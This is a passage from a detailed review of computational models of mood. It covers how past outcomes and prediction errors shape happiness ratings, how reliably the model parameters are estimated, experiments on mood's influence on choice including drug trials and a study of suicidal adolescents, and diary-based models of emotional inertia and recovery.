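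The two studies found consistent results for baseline mood, which an ordinary average of the ratings would mostly capture. Their results for the weight on prediction errors conflict only if one expects a total symptom score to relate to that weight in the same way as its components do.

### The same people, two weeks apart

To be useful in a clinic, these parameters would need to remain stable in a person whose condition has not changed. Carrillo and colleagues tested this in 163 healthy volunteers, using three games and two sessions two weeks apart.

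The lottery resembled the original gambling game. In the quiz, hard and easy stretches of general knowledge questions produced runs of failure and success. In the puzzle game, people chose the item that best continued a series. All three answers were defensible, so the experimenters could decide in advance when to tell players they were right, while the players believed the feedback depended on their answers. After each result, players made an unrelated choice about effort, delay or risk, and then rated their mood.

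The equation had these parts, where f is the result as the player perceives it and out is the actual result:

m(t) = w0 + wf·Σ γ^(t−j)·f(j) + we·Σ γ^(t−j)·EV(j) + wT·t

f(t) = out(t) + δ·m(t−1)

The parameter δ lets mood affect how the next result is perceived, which Eldar and Niv's theory gives a reason to expect. A positive δ makes results look better in a good mood, and a negative one makes them look worse. Carrillo and colleagues built eight versions of the model by including or leaving out expected value, δ, and different responses to good and bad results. They added two simpler models, one in which mood follows a straight line over time and one with no memory beyond the last result.

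Before fitting the model to real people's data, the researchers simulated 200 artificial people for each kind of result and checked whether the fits returned the right answer. When the data came from a version of the model in which good and bad results had different effects, the comparison wrongly picked a version without that difference, so the researchers dropped such versions. The study therefore leaves open whether people react more strongly to losses than to wins.

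In the real data, the winning version contained feedback and δ but no expected value. This conflicts with every study of the gambling game, where expectations mattered. Poor measurement may explain the conflict for the quiz and puzzles. The researchers estimated expectations in the quiz from how many other people had known the answer, and in the puzzles from the player's stated confidence. But the lottery's expected values were exact, and Carrillo and colleagues say they have no robust explanation for the result there.

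The design may have contributed. The unrelated choice came between the result and the rating, and rating their mood on every trial may have fixed players' attention on the latest result. The lottery was also a weak test. The researchers excluded 17 of its 54 players because their ratings hardly varied, and mood correlated with the average of the last three results at only 0.08, compared with 0.21 in the quiz and 0.24 in the puzzles.

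Even the winning version described mood better than a straight line in time for only 54% of lottery players and about 70% of the others (see the first section). For the rest, a steady drift described mood as well as any response to events did.

### From forgetting factor to half-life

The mean forgetting factor in the lottery and the quiz was 0.78. The half-life of an event's effect, in trials, is

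half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(γ)

which gives 2.8 trials for 0.78. For the puzzles, with a mean of 0.69, it is 1.9 trials, and for the original scanner study, with 0.61, it is 1.4. Keren and colleagues' players made 81 choices in 15 minutes, and at that pace 2.8 trials last about half a minute.

Individual half-lives can differ widely from that of the average γ. In the lottery, γ had a standard deviation of 0.19. Someone one standard deviation below the mean, at 0.59, has a half-life of 1.3 trials, and someone one above, at 0.97, has a half-life of 23 trials. When γ is near 1, a small error in its value therefore greatly changes how long a mood seems to last.

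### What stayed the same

Carrillo and colleagues compared how much each parameter changed within a person with how much it differed between people. Below 1, a parameter distinguishes people from one another better than it distinguishes one person's two sessions. Here are their figures, converted from logarithms to plain ratios:

| Parameter | Lottery | Quiz | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline mood | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
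| Weight of feedback | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trend with time | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Forgetting factor γ | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mood's effect on perception δ | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Only the weight of feedback is below 1 in every game, while baseline mood is below 1 in two games. This is consistent with the correlations between sessions, which were moderate for these two parameters and about 0.2 for the forgetting factor in the quiz and puzzles.

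Half of the puzzle players got the same sequence of right and wrong answers in both sessions, and the other half got a different sequence in each. The weight of feedback correlated between sessions at 0.77 for the first group and 0.59 for the second. This difference was not significant, so the parameters do not seem to depend much on the particular sequence.

An unstable estimate of the forgetting factor γ does not prove that the person changed. In the simulations with realistic noise, the correlation between true and estimated γ could be as low as 0.51. If a person's true γ never changed, two estimates that imprecise would correlate with each other at only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26, which is close to the observed 0.22. γ may still be a lasting trait, as Blain and Rutledge suggested after finding that estimates from two versions of their game correlated at 0.41.

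For δ, the simulations give a clearer reason for doubt. If we leave out the baseline and the trend, Carrillo and colleagues' two lines combine into

m(t) = (γ + wf·δ)·m(t−1) + wf·out(t)

With a feedback weight of 0.06, as in the lottery, a player with a γ of 0.78 and a δ of 1 has almost the same mood from trial to trial as one with a γ of 0.84 and no bias, so the ratings contain very little information to tell them apart. Under realistic noise, estimates of δ correlated with the true values at less than 0.40. In real players, the average estimate did not differ from zero, and individual estimates ranged widely on both sides.

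The winning version still includes δ. Some people may have a positive bias and others a negative one, or δ may reflect some other dependence of each rating on the last. Neither the recovery nor the stability of δ is good enough to decide between these explanations.

Carrillo and colleagues also found that asking for mood every few trials did no harm if the game was long enough to yield the same number of ratings. Filling in the missing ratings by linear interpolation, a common practice, did a lot of harm. Fits to the filled-in data favoured complicated versions of the model even when a simple one had generated the data.

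The parameters were also no more stable than simpler measures. A person's average mood rating correlated between sessions at 0.74 in the quiz and 0.72 in the puzzles, more strongly than the fitted baseline did. A psychiatrist who wanted only a stable measure could therefore average the ratings without fitting the model.

### Which parts of the equation are secure

In every game, recent good and bad results have affected reported mood, and their influence has faded over the next few trials. The weight on results and the baseline are also the parameters that simulations recover well and that stay stable within a person from one fortnight to the next. In both the 2017 and 2026 studies, people with more severe depression tended to have a lower baseline. The equation needs a term for time as well, but the rate at which mood declines varies so much between sessions that it is a poor measure of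 the individual.

The role of expectations in mood is well established only for the gambling game with stated odds, where prediction errors outweighed expected value in London, Belgium and China and on thousands of phones. Prediction errors also outweighed expectations in Blain and Rutledge's racing game, but these errors concerned the chance of winning, not the size of the prize. In Carrillo and colleagues' games, the best version of the model had no term for expectations. A general equation for mood would have to specify which expectations count, and no study has yet established a rule for that.

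It is still unclear how the influence of past events on mood fades, because a model with exponential decay can give more weight to either early or late events, depending on its expectation term. The effect of mood on how people perceive results is the least certain part of the account. Mood ratings alone can hardly reveal it, because a mood that biases perception of the next result produces ratings much like those of a mood that fades slowly. Choices may be more informative, because a biased view of results should also change what people decide to do.

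## Experiments on how mood feeds back into choice

If a good mood makes rewards seem bigger, people should later prefer options that rewarded them while they felt good. Researchers can test this without relying on mood ratings alone by changing people's mood partway through a game and looking at what they choose afterwards.

The strongest experiments use a rigged draw or quiz, so that researchers control who gets good news. Studies that only record mood and choice are weaker, because tiredness or illness could affect both. Even an event that researchers control, such as a film clip, may change choices in ways other than through mood.

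### A spin of the wheel

Eldar and Niv had 56 people play three games with slot machines. Each game had three new machines, which paid 25 cents on 20%, 40% or 60% of plays, and players learned by trial and error which paid best. Between the first and second games, a wheel of fortune turned for 42 seconds. The researchers had rigged it so that half the players won $7 in real money and the other half lost the same amount.

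Players rated their feelings from −5 to 5. In the game after the draw, the winners' ratings were 0.38 higher than before and the losers' were 0.97 lower. By the third game the two groups no longer differed significantly.

In a final game, players chose between machines that had the same odds but came from different earlier games. They did not see the results, so they had to rely on what they had already learned. Since the wheel's effect on mood had largely worn off, their choices mostly reflected how they had valued the machines while that effect lasted.

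The players also filled in a questionnaire that measures proneness to unstable, elevated moods. Among high scorers, those who had won the wheel draw preferred machines they had encountered after it, and those who had lost preferred machines they had encountered before it. Low scorers did not show this bias. The pattern appeared among 30 people in a laboratory and again among 26 in a brain scanner, with a p-value of 0.05 each time, so each result alone is borderline.

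When asked how often each machine paid, the players showed no bias. This fits the idea that mood changed how good a win seemed, not how likely. In the scanner, the striatum's response to the 25-cent wins also changed after the draw. It grew more in winners with higher questionnaire scores and shrank more in losers with higher scores.

The researchers controlled the wheel but not the players' temperaments, so another trait that goes with unstable moods could explain why only some people showed the bias. The fitted strength of the bias correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.30, so the scores account for about 9% of its variation between people. Such parameters are hard to estimate, as the simulations in the previous section showed.

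### Costly offers during a good run

The wheel changed what people learned about the machines. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether mood also changes choices when there is nothing to learn. The 102 participants took a quiz with easy and hard stretches, like the one in the previous section, in two sessions about two weeks apart. In the easy (good) stretches, the program also marked half of the wrong answers as right, so people were told they were right on 76% of questions, compared with 22% in the hard (bad) stretches.

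After each answer, participants chose between a small sum with no drawback and €30 that came with a risk of losing €10 instead, a delay, stairs to climb or foreign text to copy. One offer required a wait of just over nine months. After choosing, they rated their mood.

People differ in how much they mind waiting or climbing stairs, so a program used each person's earlier choices to keep the two options close to equally attractive. This made small influences easier to detect. It also counteracted the effect the researchers were looking for, because when someone kept choosing to wait or climb, the program offered them more money for doing neither.

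People still chose the costly option 5.1 percentage points more often in the good stretches. The difference appeared in both sessions and ranged from 3.4 to 7.3 points across the four kinds of cost. The rule that best described the choices was

P(costly) = 1 / (1 + exp( −β0·(1 + βm·mood) − β1·DV ))

DV is the value of the €30 option, after allowing for any delay or effort, minus the value of the small sum. A delay shrinks the value of the €30 by a constant proportion per unit of time, while effort subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the effort. β1 sets how strictly choices follow DV, like β in the first section. β0 is a general tendency to choose the €30 option, whatever its value. The term βm·mood strengthens or weakens that tendency, and βm averaged 0.61.

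Suppose that β0 is 0.4 and that a mood of 1 is one standard deviation above this person's average.

| Mood | Options equally good (β1·DV = 0) | Costly option much better (β1·DV = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 54% | 96% |
| 0 | 60% | 97% |
| 1 | 66% | 97% |

Mood can change close decisions but hardly affects easy ones. Because the rule multiplies β0 by mood, a better mood has the odd effect of pushing someone with a negative β0 further away from costly options. Adding mood as a separate term, instead of multiplying β0 by it, would avoid this.

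Heerema and colleagues also tried a rule in which mood changes the weight on reward, but it described the choices much less well. This suggests that mood enters through the choice rule, the third route in the first section. MAGNETO, the theory of mood as the average return on effort, predicts such an effect, but Eldar and Niv's equations, in which mood alters learning, do not. MAGNETO's creators were on the research team.

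Several findings suggest that mood influenced choices in addition to the latest feedback. The latest feedback had the larger effect, but the mood people reported before it also predicted their choices. People whose mood changed more between good and bad stretches also changed their choices more, whereas the difference in how much good news they received did not predict the change in their choices.

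However, the feeling that affects choice may not be happiness. In a pilot study of 25 people, which measured happiness and tension on separate scales, people felt happier and calmer in good stretches and sadder and tenser in bad ones, but mood had no significant effect on choice. In *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* (2022), people rated their valence and arousal as they made risky choices. Higher arousal went with greater aversion to losses and risk, while valence did not reliably change either. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that people in a losing run avoid costs because they are tense.

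### When winning makes people cautious

Good results can also have the opposite effect. Neville, Dayan and colleagues gave 39 students a version of the judgement bias task (*Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect*, 2021). Researchers devised the task to infer an animal's mood from how it treats ambiguous signals. In the original experiment, rats learned that one tone meant food and another meant a burst of unpleasant noise. Rats from unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever for food when they heard a tone between the two (described in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, 2026).

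The students held down a key while dots moved across a screen. If the dots drifted one way, holding the key for two seconds won money, and if they drifted the other way, it lost money. Releasing the key early neither won nor lost money. Some displays were so close to random that holding on was a gamble. After every ten trials, the students marked on a grid how pleasant and how aroused they felt.

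Students in Neville and colleagues' experiment gambled less when their recent earnings had been high or their last result had been good. Neville and colleagues had expected a good run to make students feel better and take more risks. Heerema and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this finding, because good news made their participants more willing to take a risk.

| | Heerema and colleagues | Neville and colleagues |
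|---|---|---|
| Source of good and bad news | Feedback on an unrelated quiz | Money won and lost in the same task |
| Mood ratings | After every choice | After every ten trials |
| Link between mood and choice | Better rated mood, more costly choices | Happier students tended to be more cautious (p = 0.06) |
| Effect of a good run | More costly choices | Fewer gambles |

The mood ratings show that Neville and colleagues' main result may not concern mood. Students' average earnings changed their choices without detectably changing how they felt. They felt better when results beat their expectations, but these prediction errors did not detectably change their choices. The only sign that feelings mattered was that happier students tended to be more cautious. This is a comparison between students, so it cannot show what happens when one student's mood improves.

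The task probably explains the effect of earnings. Neville and colleagues suggest that people in poor conditions gamble because they have little to lose, and Trimmer and colleagues' hungry animal approaches danger for the same reason. A student who has just won money has something to protect. They may also expect a losing display after a winning one, although the order was random. Neither reason applies to the quiz, where a correct answer about a novel gives no information about the next offer.

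Both results can therefore be right. An experimenter could test this by inserting rigged quiz questions between the dot displays. If mood and winnings have separate effects, good quiz feedback should make the students hold on, while money won from the dots should make them let go.

### Do feelings predict choices better than values do?

A broader claim is that feelings explain choices that the amounts of money at stake do not. *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that predicts choices from people's feelings about gains and losses, and it outperformed existing models based on value alone.

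Charpentier and colleagues' model also explains loss aversion, people's reluctance to accept an even chance of winning or losing similar amounts, differently from the standard account, which holds that a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. They found no such asymmetry in feelings, but people gave feelings about losses more weight when choosing. For example, suppose winning $10 feels like +3 and losing $10 feels like −3. If feelings about losses count double, an even gamble scores 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = −1.5, and the person refuses it.

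People may also learn what to choose from how they feel. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, had 101 people repeatedly choose between two pictures, each of which brought a win or loss of up to $5. After every choice, people saw the results of both pictures, and on two thirds of the trials they rated how they felt. Their feelings depended on the reward and on how it compared with what they had expected and with the result of the picture they had rejected. Over three learning tasks, people came to prefer options that had made them feel better, as well as options that had paid more.

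In 2021 Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall reported on the role of emotion prediction errors in social decisions. An emotion prediction error is how a person feels minus how they expected to feel. If someone expects another player's offer to feel like +20 on a pleasantness scale and it feels like −30, the error is −50. In studies with about 1,000 people, these errors influenced decisions to punish or forgive the other player more strongly than errors in predicting money did.

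Sceptics reply that feelings are by-products of value. As Shenhav describes this view in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the brain works out what things are worth, and feelings are just a readout of the result. Happiness, for instance, would summarise prediction errors, and regret would reflect the value of a rejected option.

The by-product view can explain why ratings predict choices. Suppose $5 matters as much to one player as $10 does to another. A model that contains only the dollar amounts misses this difference, but the players' ratings reflect it. Adding the ratings improves the predictions because they measure value more accurately than the dollar amounts do, even if feelings have no effect on choice.

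Shenhav rejects this view and proposes that feelings are the only form of value that drives deliberate or impulsive action. In this account, people constantly imagine future situations, each with some feeling attached, and act to reach the ones that feel better. Shenhav argues that rival theories have not explained where values come from if not from feelings, or how meals, films and holidays come to be valued on the same scale.

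Shenhav counts mild, brief and nearly neutral feelings as well as strong ones, which answers the objection that strong feelings are too rare to guide everything people do. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a choice that seems unemotional could always depend on a feeling too faint to report. In the dot task, earnings changed the students' choices without changing their ratings of their current feelings. This is not a clear counterexample, because Shenhav's claim is about the feelings people expect.

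Better predictions cannot settle whether mood influences choice or is only a by-product. A more direct test changes how people feel without changing the options. The quiz does this, since feedback about trivia does not alter the value of €30 in nine months. A defender of the by-product view can still say that the feedback made people bolder directly and cheered them up as a side effect. Heerema and colleagues suggest that people may be able to counteract the bias by realising that their mood is affecting them. If a warning about the quiz removed its effect on choices, as a reminder about the weather removed its effect on life satisfaction, that would be evidence that the feeling had influenced those choices.

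### Brain activity before the options appear

A mood that affects choices should be detectable in the brain before a person sees the options. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018) looked for it in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, using an earlier version of the quiz. After each question and several seconds of rest, participants decided whether to accept a challenge to squeeze a handgrip with a force inside a target range. They could win up to €5 if they succeeded or lose up to €5 if they failed. If they declined, they still had to squeeze, but with only 50 cents at stake.

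The researchers calculated the mood of the 23 people in the scanner from the feedback each person received, using an equation fitted to the mood ratings of 23 others. They did not ask the people in the scanner about their mood, because answering might have affected their choices. When the calculated mood was high, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also responds to how much people value things, was more active. The anterior insula, which responds to pain and losses, was less active.

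In their model of the choices, p is the person's estimated chance of success:

value of accepting = p·kg·gain − (1 − p)·kl·loss

Greater activity in the prefrontal region before the offer was associated with a larger kg, the weight on gains, and greater activity in the insula with a larger kl, the weight on losses. Between the lowest and highest moods, acceptance differed by about 4 percentage points across all offers and about 15 percentage points across offers that were not easy to accept or refuse.

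Suppose p is 0.5, both weights are 1 and the possible loss is €2. If a good mood raises kg to 1.2, the value of a challenge with a gain of €4 rises from 1 to 1.4, but the value of one with a gain of €1 rises only from −0.5 to −0.4. Under Heerema and colleagues' rule, a good mood would add the same amount to both. Vinckier and colleagues found such a constant effect implausible in their data, whereas Heerema and colleagues found it far more plausible than a change in the weight on reward.

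Members of the same laboratory ran both studies, so the disagreement probably comes from the choices or the models. Heerema and colleagues did not fit a version in which mood changes the weight on costs, because they judged that its four extra parameters would rule it out. That version is the closest to what Vinckier and colleagues found in the insula. It is therefore still unclear whether a good mood makes rewards look larger or costs look smaller.

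The calculated mood has its own weakness, because people rated their mood on only about a third of the trials and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. Carrillo and colleagues later found that interpolation can favour needlessly complicated models. However, the links between brain activity and mood were similar when the researchers used only the actual ratings.

In 2022 Romane Cecchi and others reported a similar experiment with 30 people who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Electrodes record activity much more quickly than a scanner, which makes it easier to separate activity before an offer from the response to it. As in the earlier experiment, high activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accompanied good moods and risk taking, and high activity in part of the insula accompanied bad moods and caution.

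In both experiments, the researchers manipulated the feedback but only measured the brain activity. They showed that activity in these regions changes with mood and predicts choices, but not that changing the activity would change the choices.

### Drugs and distancing

In 2015 Rutledge and colleagues gave people either a placebo or L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, before they played a version of the gambling game with happiness ratings. On L-DOPA, people gambled more when they could win something but not when they could only lose. Some rewards also made them happier than they did on placebo. A stronger pull towards gambles with possible gains, whatever the size of the gain, explained the choices better than a change in how people valued risk. Because L-DOPA altered both happiness and choices, the trial can't show whether one caused the other.

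Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020), in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, combined a drug with the wheel of fortune. They randomly assigned 64 healthy volunteers to take either a placebo or citalopram, an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant that acts on serotonin), for a week. On the first and last days, volunteers learned which pictures tended to pay 3 pence, watched the wheel, and then learned about new pictures. Each volunteer won £7 to £9 on one of these days and lost a similar amount on the other.

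Volunteers later preferred pictures they had learned about in a better mood, even when the odds of reward were the same. After a win, this preference was stronger in the citalopram group than in the placebo group. After a loss, the groups did not differ. The drug did not change how happy the win made people or how well they learned in general. In the best-fitting model, the difference arises because a good mood makes rewards seem larger, and citalopram strengthens this effect.

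Michely and colleagues suggest that this could explain why antidepressants take weeks to help. If the drug makes good events count for more while a person feels well, each small improvement makes further improvement more likely. Their trial tested only part of this explanation. The volunteers were not depressed, and their mood did not improve more on the drug. To see whether patients with the largest early bias recover the most, a trial would need to follow them for several weeks.

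Dercon, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Common psychiatric treatments alter affective dynamics*, studied 935 people who rated their happiness, confidence or engagement after each trial of an online learning game. The researchers randomly assigned 459 of them to practise cognitive distancing, a psychotherapy technique that involves stepping back from one's emotional reactions. Another comparison involved the 130 participants who said they were taking antidepressants, but those drugs were not randomly assigned.

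Distancing slowed the decline in happiness during the game. The evidence that it also made happiness depend more on recent results was weaker. In people on antidepressants, happiness tended to depend less on recent results, with a forgetting factor about 12.5% higher. If the factor would otherwise be 0.7, that raises it to 0.79 and lengthens the half-life of an event's effect from 1.9 trials to 2.9.

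The antidepressant users' baseline happiness was also 3.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than that of non-users with similar current symptoms. This comparison may be misleading, because a user with mild symptoms now may have been very ill before, while a non-user with the same symptoms may never have been. The users' higher forgetting factor might also come partly from illness, since people with more symptoms had higher factors too. The link with antidepressants was somewhat weaker but remained after the researchers adjusted for symptoms.

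Michely and colleagues' trial supports a causal claim about antidepressants, but only for a week of treatment in healthy people. Dercon and colleagues' sample includes people who take the drugs in ordinary life, but it cannot show that the drugs caused the differences. Their only result from random assignment is the one on distancing, and it concerns how happiness changes during a game, not how happiness affects later choices.

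### Risk taking in suicidal adolescents

Wang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, studied 83 adolescents in hospital with mood or anxiety disorders, 58 of whom had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 118 healthy adolescents. Everyone made 90 choices in a version of the gambling game with happiness ratings.

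The suicidal patients gambled more than both other groups. The researchers' best model of the choices explained this with an approach parameter, a, which adds a pull towards gambles with possible gains:

P(gamble) = (1 − a)·P0 + a

P0 is the probability of gambling based on the values alone. When a is 0.2, a 50% probability of gambling rises to 60%, and a 10% probability rises to 28%. L-DOPA strengthened the same kind of pull toward gambling in the 2015 trial. The suicidal patients did not differ reliably in how they valued risk or losses.

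The suicidal patients' mood was lower from the start. It responded less to sure rewards than the other groups' mood did, but similarly to the results of gambles. Among the suicidal patients, those whose mood responded least to sure rewards tended to gamble more, with a correlation of −0.27. One interpretation is that they get little pleasure from a safe reward, so they pass it up.

The researchers did not manipulate mood, so it is unclear whether a weak response to safe rewards leads to gambling or the illness causes both. The estimate of that response comes only from trials on which a patient took the sure amount, so it is based on less data for the patients who gambled most. Nearly all the patients were taking medication, but the differences between the patient groups remained after the researchers allowed for this.

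Wang and colleagues then analysed 747 people from the general population who had played the same game, 129 of whom had reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Those 129 again showed a stronger approach parameter and a weaker mood response to sure rewards. But the mood response no longer correlated with gambling, and that correlation had been the only direct evidence that mood affected choice. Predictions of suicidal thoughts from these two parameters correlated with people's answers at only 0.07, far too weakly to identify who is at risk.

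## Diary studies of how feelings persist and return to baseline

A lost bet in a laboratory game lowers mood for about a minute, but a failed exam or a quarrel at home can lower it for a day, and experimenters aren't allowed to cause such events. To study these longer-lasting feelings, psychologists use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day, for days or weeks, to rate how they feel at that moment. This avoids relying on later recall, which may be distorted.

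A diary study that prompts people ten times a day for a week can collect up to 70 reports from each person, and people usually answer more than 80% of the prompts. The ratings show how a feeling changes from one report to the next but rarely what caused the change.

### Feelings followed by their opposite

Before such diaries were common, Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974 that a strong feeling sets off a slower one in the opposite direction. The first process, a, starts and stops with the event. The opponent process, b, builds up and fades gradually, and the person feels the difference between the two. Solomon and Corbit also proposed that b grows with repetition while a stays the same. Novice parachutists, for example, are terrified during the jump and somewhat relieved afterwards, whereas experienced ones are only tense beforehand and feel a longer-lasting elation after landing.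 The theory explains drug tolerance in the same way, since each dose brings less pleasure and more misery afterwards as b grows.

A simple way to write the idea down is

felt(t) = a(t) − b(t)

b(t) = b(t−1) + k·( s·a(t) − b(t−1) )

where k is how fast the opponent process moves and s is its strength. Suppose that a is −10 during five moments of a jump and zero after landing, that k is 0.3, and that practice raises s from 0.5 to 0.9.

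| | Jump, moment 1 | Moment 3 | Moment 5 | After landing, moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −8.5 | −6.7 | −5.8 | +2.9 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Experienced | −7.3 | −4.1 | −2.5 | +5.2 | +3.7 | +2.6 |

If mood were a leaky integrator of the event itself, it would rise back to zero after a parachutist landed but never become positive. A mood that sums prediction errors could also become positive. But a safe landing surprises a novice more than a veteran, so relief from prediction errors should shrink with practice, whereas Solomon and Corbit's theory predicts that relief grows.

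Among the models that researchers fit to diaries, the damped linear oscillator is the most similar to an opponent process. *Computational models for affect dynamics* (Vanhasbroeck, Ariens and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a pendulum slowed by friction. After a disturbance, the feeling swings past its resting point, comes back, overshoots again by less, and then settles, whereas an opponent process overshoots only once.

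If feelings often swung from one side of a person's average to the other between prompts, consecutive ratings would correlate negatively. Loossens, Mestdagh and colleagues (2020), in *The Affective Ising Model*, found negative correlations in only a few of 685 week-long diaries, and those were small. The prompts came 72 minutes apart on average, though, so the study could have missed a rebound that ended within an hour.

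### A home base that pulls feelings back

Kuppens, Oravecz and Tuerlinckx (2010), in *Feelings Change*, proposed a model called DynAffect, in which each person has a home base, a level of pleasantness and arousal to which feelings tend to return. For one of these dimensions, the equations are

rating(t) = feeling(t) + error

rate of change of feeling = β·( home base − feeling ) + random pushes

The attractor strength, β, sets how hard the home base pulls. The random pushes stand for everything that happens to the person, since the diary doesn't record it. Without further pushes, the feeling returns along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens:

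feeling after time t = home base + ( starting feeling − home base )·exp( −β·t )

Suppose a woman's home base is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. At 9 a.m. she learns that her project has been cancelled, and her feeling drops to 20. Here is her recovery if β is 0.5 per hour, compared with that of a colleague who has the same home base but a β of 0.2 per hour. Both β values are invented.

| Hours after the news | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
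|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 20 | 36 | 45 | 55 | 59 |
| β = 0.2 | 20 | 27 | 33 | 42 | 52 |

Her feelings return halfway to baseline in 1.4 hours, and her colleague's in 3.5 hours. This is the leaky integrator again, but in continuous time. The forgetting factor between two reports is exp(−β × the time between them). If β is 0.5 per hour, the factor is 0.50 for reports 84 minutes apart and 0.87 for reports 17 minutes apart.

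Those are the average intervals in two diary studies by Kuppens and colleagues. In one, 79 students marked their pleasantness and arousal on a grid ten times a day for two weeks. In the other, 60 students did so 50 times a day for four days. The full model described both sets of diaries much better than a version with no pull, in which feelings wander without limit, and a version with an infinitely strong pull, in which each report is unrelated to the last. It also did better than versions in which everyone had the same β or the same variability.

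To test the model's predictions, the researchers left out each student's last report and computed a range that should have contained it 95% of the time. The range contained the last arousal report for 91% of students in one study and 95% in the other. It contained the last pleasantness report for only 80% and 82%, so pleasantness probably makes larger jumps than the model allows.

The estimated β was clearly larger in the study with frequent beeps. If all of a person's feelings returned to baseline at one constant rate, the spacing of the beeps should not affect the estimate. Kuppens and colleagues suggest that people regulate short emotional episodes more forcefully than slow changes. A model of one person may then need two rates of return, a fast one for emotions and a slow one for moods. The studies used different students, so differences between the samples may also have contributed.

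Students who scored higher on neuroticism had a less pleasant home base and more variable pleasantness. In the two-week study, how quickly pleasantness returned to base did not correlate reliably with any questionnaire. In both studies, people who habitually reinterpret upsetting events returned to their usual arousal faster. This fits the view that β reflects regulation, but the same β could describe a person who works at calming down or one whose feelings simply fade.

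In their 2021 chapter, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues caution that the model's assumptions are very general. Most people would have guessed that feelings fluctuate around a usual level, so confirming this is less informative than confirming a risky prediction.

### Emotional inertia and wellbeing

Much diary research uses a simpler equation, in which each report is one step:

rating(t) = constant + φ·rating(t−1) + noise

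Psychologists call φ emotional inertia. It plays the same role as the forgetting factor, and a high value may mean that a person's feelings persist regardless of what happens around her.

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Marlies Houben and colleagues found that people with lower wellbeing had emotions that were more inert, but also more variable and more unstable (their ratings changed more from one report to the next). The equation can accommodate these seemingly conflicting findings. The variance of the ratings is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ², so raising φ from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the ratings' variance by about 2.7, because the effects of successive pushes accumulate when they fade slowly. The same increase in φ reduces the average squared change between consecutive ratings by a third. People who are both more inert and more unstable must therefore also receive larger pushes, either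 because more happens to them or because they react more strongly.

Houben also co-wrote the most serious challenge to this line of research, *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019). The team combined 15 diary studies with 1,777 participants in total and calculated 16 measures for each person, including inertia, instability, and the correlation between positive and negative feelings. They used these measures to predict life satisfaction and symptoms of depression and borderline personality disorder, testing each prediction on a person left out of the fit. The table gives the share of differences between people that the predictions explained.

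| Measures available | Depressive symptoms | Borderline symptoms | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average positive and negative feeling | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| Averages and standard deviations | 21% | 28% | 18% |
| All 16 measures | 20% | 27% | 17% |

Average feelings alone predicted depression and life satisfaction as well as anything else did. For borderline symptoms, it also helped to know how much feelings varied, but not the order of the ups and downs. Averages and standard deviations explained at most 8% of the variation in inertia, so inertia was largely distinct from them, but it explained at most 3% of the differences in wellbeing even when it was the only predictor.

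One reply is that diaries measure inertia badly. Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues (2023) report in *Chasing consistency* that earlier daily-life studies attributed 10% to 50% of the variation in ratings to measurement error. Random error largely cancels out in an average, but it lowers the estimate of inertia because the noise in one rating is unrelated to the noise in the next. If a person's true φ is 0.6, the estimate will be about 0.54 when a tenth of the variation is error and 0.30 when half of it is, so two equally inert people could look very different. A better rating scale may not help much. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues had 1,398 people go through the same series of wins and losses five times and found equally consistent ratings with every type of scale they tried.

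In *Context matters for affective chronometry*, a response to the 2019 paper, Lapate and Heller cite evidence from much shorter timescales. People who had lived with long-lasting marital strain, a risk factor for depression, at first reacted to pleasant pictures as strongly as others did, but their facial muscle response faded sooner over eight seconds. Phone prompts sent every hour or so cannot detect such a difference. On this view, recovery should be measured from a known event.

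Dejonckheere and colleagues note that averages also do well because many symptom questionnaires ask people to sum up the past week or two, which is close to asking for an average. The diaries were compared with wellbeing measured at about the same time, so the analysis does not test whether inertia predicts who will become ill later.

Other researchers doubt the original link between inertia and mental illness. Healthy people often rate their sadness or anger at or near zero, but the usual models assume that ratings are spread symmetrically. *Skewness and Staging* examines whether this floor effect biases the estimates enough to produce the link artificially.

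Persistence is still relevant to decisions. Predicting whether a manager will still be angry at a three o'clock meeting requires knowing how fast anger fades, even if that speed doesn't predict the manager's life satisfaction.

### Exam grades

William Villano and colleagues published a diary study in 2020 that did start the clock at a known event. University students stated the exam grades they expected, then rated their emotions repeatedly over the hours after they learned their actual grades. Villano and colleagues adapted the happiness equation from the gambling game, dropping the term for sure rewards because nobody gets a guaranteed grade:

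feeling(t) = baseline + w1·Σ γ^(t−j)·outcome(j) + w2·Σ γ^(t−j)·PE(j)

PE is the grade received minus the grade expected. The students' emotions followed this prediction error more closely than the grade itself.

The study extends the laboratory finding to an outcome that students care about and to a period of hours. It also measured expectations directly, which most diary studies don't do. However, the researchers couldn't assign expectations at random. Students who expect high grades may differ in other ways that affect how they take bad news, such as how much the course matters to them.

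### Emotions that push one another

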